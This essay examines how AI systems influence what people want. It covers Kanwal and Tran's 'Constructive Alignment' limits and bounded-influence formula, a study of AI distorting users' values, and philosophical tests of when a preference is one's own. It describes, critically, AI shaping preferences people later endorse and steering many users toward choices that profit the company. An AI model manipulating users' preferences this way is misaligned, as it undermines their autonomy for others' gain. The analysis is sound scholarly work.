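Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems inevitably influence what people want. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five limits:

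- It should not set a person's goals against their deeper commitments, for instance by helping them earn more for their family in a way that keeps them from seeing their family.
- The person should still approve of what happened when they look back at the end.
- The system should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
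- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran express the limit on influence as two conditions:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Here Δ(t) is the gap between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those they would have in a comparison case, such as one where the system intervenes very little. B limits the total of the gaps over the whole period, and δ limits the gap at any one time. Suppose a man would rate chilli 3, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10 over four quarters with an AI ordering his dinners, and 3, 3, 4 and 4 without it. The gaps are 0, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. If B is 8 and δ is 2, the AI stays within the first limit but breaks the second in the last quarter, when the gap is 3.

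Because the rule adds up the gaps each quarter, a one-point change counts for 40 if it lasts ten years but only 1 if it fades after a quarter. Oddly, the rule would therefore treat a lasting love of chilli as a greater intrusion than a passing craze, even if the man was delighted to have acquired the lasting taste.

A more basic difficulty is who decides which changes are good. The test of looking back uses the preferences the person has at the end, which the system may have shaped. Paul's vampires would pass it, and so would the users of an app that had made them love it. The limit on influence offers some protection, but designers have to choose B, δ and the comparison case. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention would be the wrong comparison case for someone with an addiction, who may need their preferences to change. They also acknowledge that their framework can't settle which changes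 count as improvements.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses the same problem for people whose moral judgments change over time. If people's later answers reflect better-formed views, a system should give those answers more weight, but if the answers vary at random, it should use methods that can handle noise. Developers therefore need to know why the answers changed, and people often can't tell them.

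### When a preference is still the person's own

A preference can be a person's own even if other people influenced it. Otherwise, hardly anyone would have preferences of their own. A woman who came to love hiking because her sister once made her climb a hill still loves hiking. Villiger takes a similar view of AI, arguing that a language model produces only text, which becomes a reason when a person recognises one in it and makes it their own. A graduate might decide to become a teacher after a chatbot tells her that teaching would let her watch children grow in confidence. If she thinks about this and finds that she cares, the reason is hers, though a critic might say that the chatbot made the decision for her. But she has not committed to anything if she becomes a teacher merely because the chatbot told her to.

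However, recognising a reason as one's own is a weak test. In the card-trick experiments, people sincerely explained why they liked faces they had rejected moments earlier, and they would presumably have said those reasons were theirs too.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for real conversations in which AI has distorted people's values, so it needed a practical rule for what counts as distortion. It excludes cases where the AI helped someone express "values they already held but hadn't fully examined" or corrected a factual mistake that had affected their view, and cases where the person considered the AI's opinion but reached their own conclusions. The exception for existing values fits discovered preferences, although a transcript may not show whether the person already held the value. A preference that someone constructs during the conversation has to qualify under another exception, such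 as the one for people who reach their own conclusions.

Researchers could test how much an AI influences people's preferences by varying what it does. For example, it could present the case for teaching first to some graduates and the case for law first to others. The researchers could then ask about the graduates' plans some months later, without the AI. If the order made a large and lasting difference, the graduates' preferences would be partly accidental, like the payment students wanted for hearing a noise after they had first considered 90 cents.

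For most decisions, that would be a reason to doubt the preference. But if the two careers are on a par, the graduate could have committed to either. On Chang's view, her commitment to teaching is no less her own even if a different conversation might have led her to commit to law.

Unlike a sister or a friend, an assistant may suggest the same reasons to millions of people. Even if each of them thinks a reason over before adopting it, they could end up wanting more similar things than they would have otherwise. The company behind the assistant may also profit from what they choose. A graduate who found out that the company earned a fee from the law school would have good reason to reconsider, even if every argument the assistant had given her was sound.
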